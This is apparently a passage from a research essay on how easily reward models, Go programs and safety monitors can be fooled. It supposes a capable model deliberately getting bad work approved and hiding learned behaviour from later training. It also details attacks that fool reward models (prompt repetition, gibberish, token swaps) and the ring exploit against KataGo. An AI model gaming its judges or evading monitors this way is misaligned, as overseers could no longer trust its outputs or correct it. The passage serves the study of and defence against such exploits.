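Ordinary training is therefore a much weaker attack, at least over this length of training. In the team's simulated tests, the policy trained too long often wrote good answers with minor quirks, such as too much formatting. The attacking policy found severe mistakes in the targets, even though it started from a model with only 8 billion parameters. One target gave high scores to answers that merely repeated the prompt, another accepted gibberish in the middle of a long answer, and the largest gave high scores to text without punctuation. The low figures for ordinary training would therefore offer little reassurance if a capable model were deliberately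 trying to get bad work approved.

The team then added about 1,000 of these bad answers to the reward model's training data and repeated the process. After two rounds, their attack stopped working, and RLHF could run for two to three times as many steps before the policy got worse. The process took 672 GPU-hours, compared with 224 for ordinary RLHF. In simulated tests, it mainly prevented the later decline and raised the policy's best score only slightly.

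### Larger reward models are not reliably harder to fool

Scale does seem to help against ordinary over-optimisation. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes an earlier finding that larger reward models and more training data reduce it, and Wolf and colleagues got better results with 160 million parameters than with 70 million.

Results differ under deliberate attack. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) attacked three sizes of Skywork-Reward-V2, a family of reward models trained on 26 million comparisons. Three of the attacks edited an answer that people had rejected until it outscored the one they had preferred, trying 256 versions per step for up to 512 steps. The fourth inserted an unrelated sentence into a good answer and succeeded if the score went up.

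| Parameters | Simple character and word edits | Gradient-guided token swaps | Swaps proposed by a language model | Unrelated sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 86% | 86% | 95% | 0.5% |
| 3 billion | 57% | 68% | 90% | 0.6% |
| 8 billion | 84% | 88% | 94% | 2.0% |

The largest model judged ordinary answers best but was about as easy to attack as the smallest. Inserted sentences fooled it four times as often as the smallest, though still rarely. Three models are too few to establish a trend, but they show that a better reward model isn't always more robust.

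Tamber and colleagues also trained their own reward models against a mixture of attacks. In a model with 3 billion parameters, this cut the success rate of simple edits from 93% to 63% and of gradient-guided swaps from 95% to 65%. The success rate of inserted sentences fell from 2.3% to almost zero, but only when the training included them. Swaps proposed by a language model still succeeded 97% of the time, although they needed more steps. Accuracy on ordinary comparisons hardly changed.

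The training also helped in RLHF. Policies trained with the hardened 8-billion-parameter reward models stayed closer to their starting point. They won about 46% of comparisons against policies trained with the ordinary reward model and lost 39% to 43%. Another language model judged these comparisons, so the test of one AI judge relied on another.

Testing a hardened model with a weak attack can make it look much more robust than it is. After one team hardened a model that scores documents for a search engine, a short search for adversarial inputs fooled it 9% of the time and a longer one 78%. A reward model that holds up in a short training run may likewise fail in a longer one.

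### The superhuman Go program that lost to a weak player

If vulnerability came from a lack of skill, a program that plays far better than any person should not be vulnerable. KataGo, the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go, is a good test of this. It learned by playing against itself and combines a neural network that evaluates positions with a search through possible moves.

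In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent against a frozen copy of KataGo. The opponent could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its weights. The first successful version got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the opponent was ahead on a technicality of the scoring rules. A simple rule against early passing stopped this attack completely.

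The team then trained a second opponent against the repaired program, using about 14% of the compute used to train KataGo. This opponent lured KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. It won 97% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, already a superhuman level, and 72% when KataGo searched ten million, which can take over an hour per move. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stayed above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

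The opponent was otherwise a weak player and lost to human amateurs. A Go expert on the team learned the trick from its games and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time without a computer's help. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, which is normally an overwhelming advantage.

KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its practice games from positions that contained such rings. The original opponent stopped winning, but after further training it won 47% of games against the updated program. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested later versions of this defence and two of their own. One alternated nine times between training an attacker and training KataGo to beat it. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer. The team then trained new attackers against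 each defence.

| Defence | Positions searched per move | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Practice from ring positions, December 2023 version | 512 | 91% |
| Practice from ring positions, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The attacker in the first row found a new trick that made KataGo needlessly give away two stones. The others still used rings, with variations that a person would handle easily. After nine rounds, KataGo beat all the earlier attackers, but a new attacker won 81% of games using less than 5% of the compute spent on training the defended program. That attacker won only 4% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions, so the defence did make attacks harder.

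A system can therefore be highly skilled on average and still fail in ways that a weak player can exploit. This evidence applies less directly to language models. KataGo's network is tiny by comparison and learned only from games against itself, which may have left gaps that more varied training would fill. The attackers also had extensive access to the program, which never changed during the attack, and could practice against it without limit. A policy gets similar practice against a reward model between the reward model's updates, but not against a monitor whose verdicts it never receives.

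### Which inputs does the judge have to get right?

A judge used in training only has to be right about the answers the policy produces and those it could soon learn to produce. These are a much smaller set than all possible text. The number of rounds of correction needed, multiplied by the cost of finding and labelling the mistakes in each, is therefore a better guide to the judge's cost than the cost of robustness to every small change in an image.

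That number depends on how well corrections generalise. In Bukharin and colleagues' experiment, two rounds stopped one kind of attack. In Go, nine rounds didn't eliminate even one family of tricks, and training the attackers took 18 times as much compute as training the defenders. Policies that are more capable or trained for longer can also find more answers, so a judge that was good enough for one model may not be good enough for the next.

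The cost also depends on how much harm a mistake does. Some researchers expect exploited reward models to be mostly a commercial nuisance, because the product gets visibly worse and its maker has a strong reason to fix it. Gleave worries that rewarding bad behaviour even temporarily could teach a model something that later training hides rather than removes. Wolf and colleagues found that their policies recovered poorly from over-optimisation. The policies had lost variety in their answers, but nothing suggests that they had learned to hide anything.

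A monitor that guards against a catastrophic action has to catch the first attempt, because it can't rely on later correction. However, it can block uncertain cases and pass them to a person. Developers can also keep its verdicts out of training, so that training doesn't give the main model practice at fooling it. This takes no extra compute, but developers then can't use the monitor to train away the behaviour it detects.
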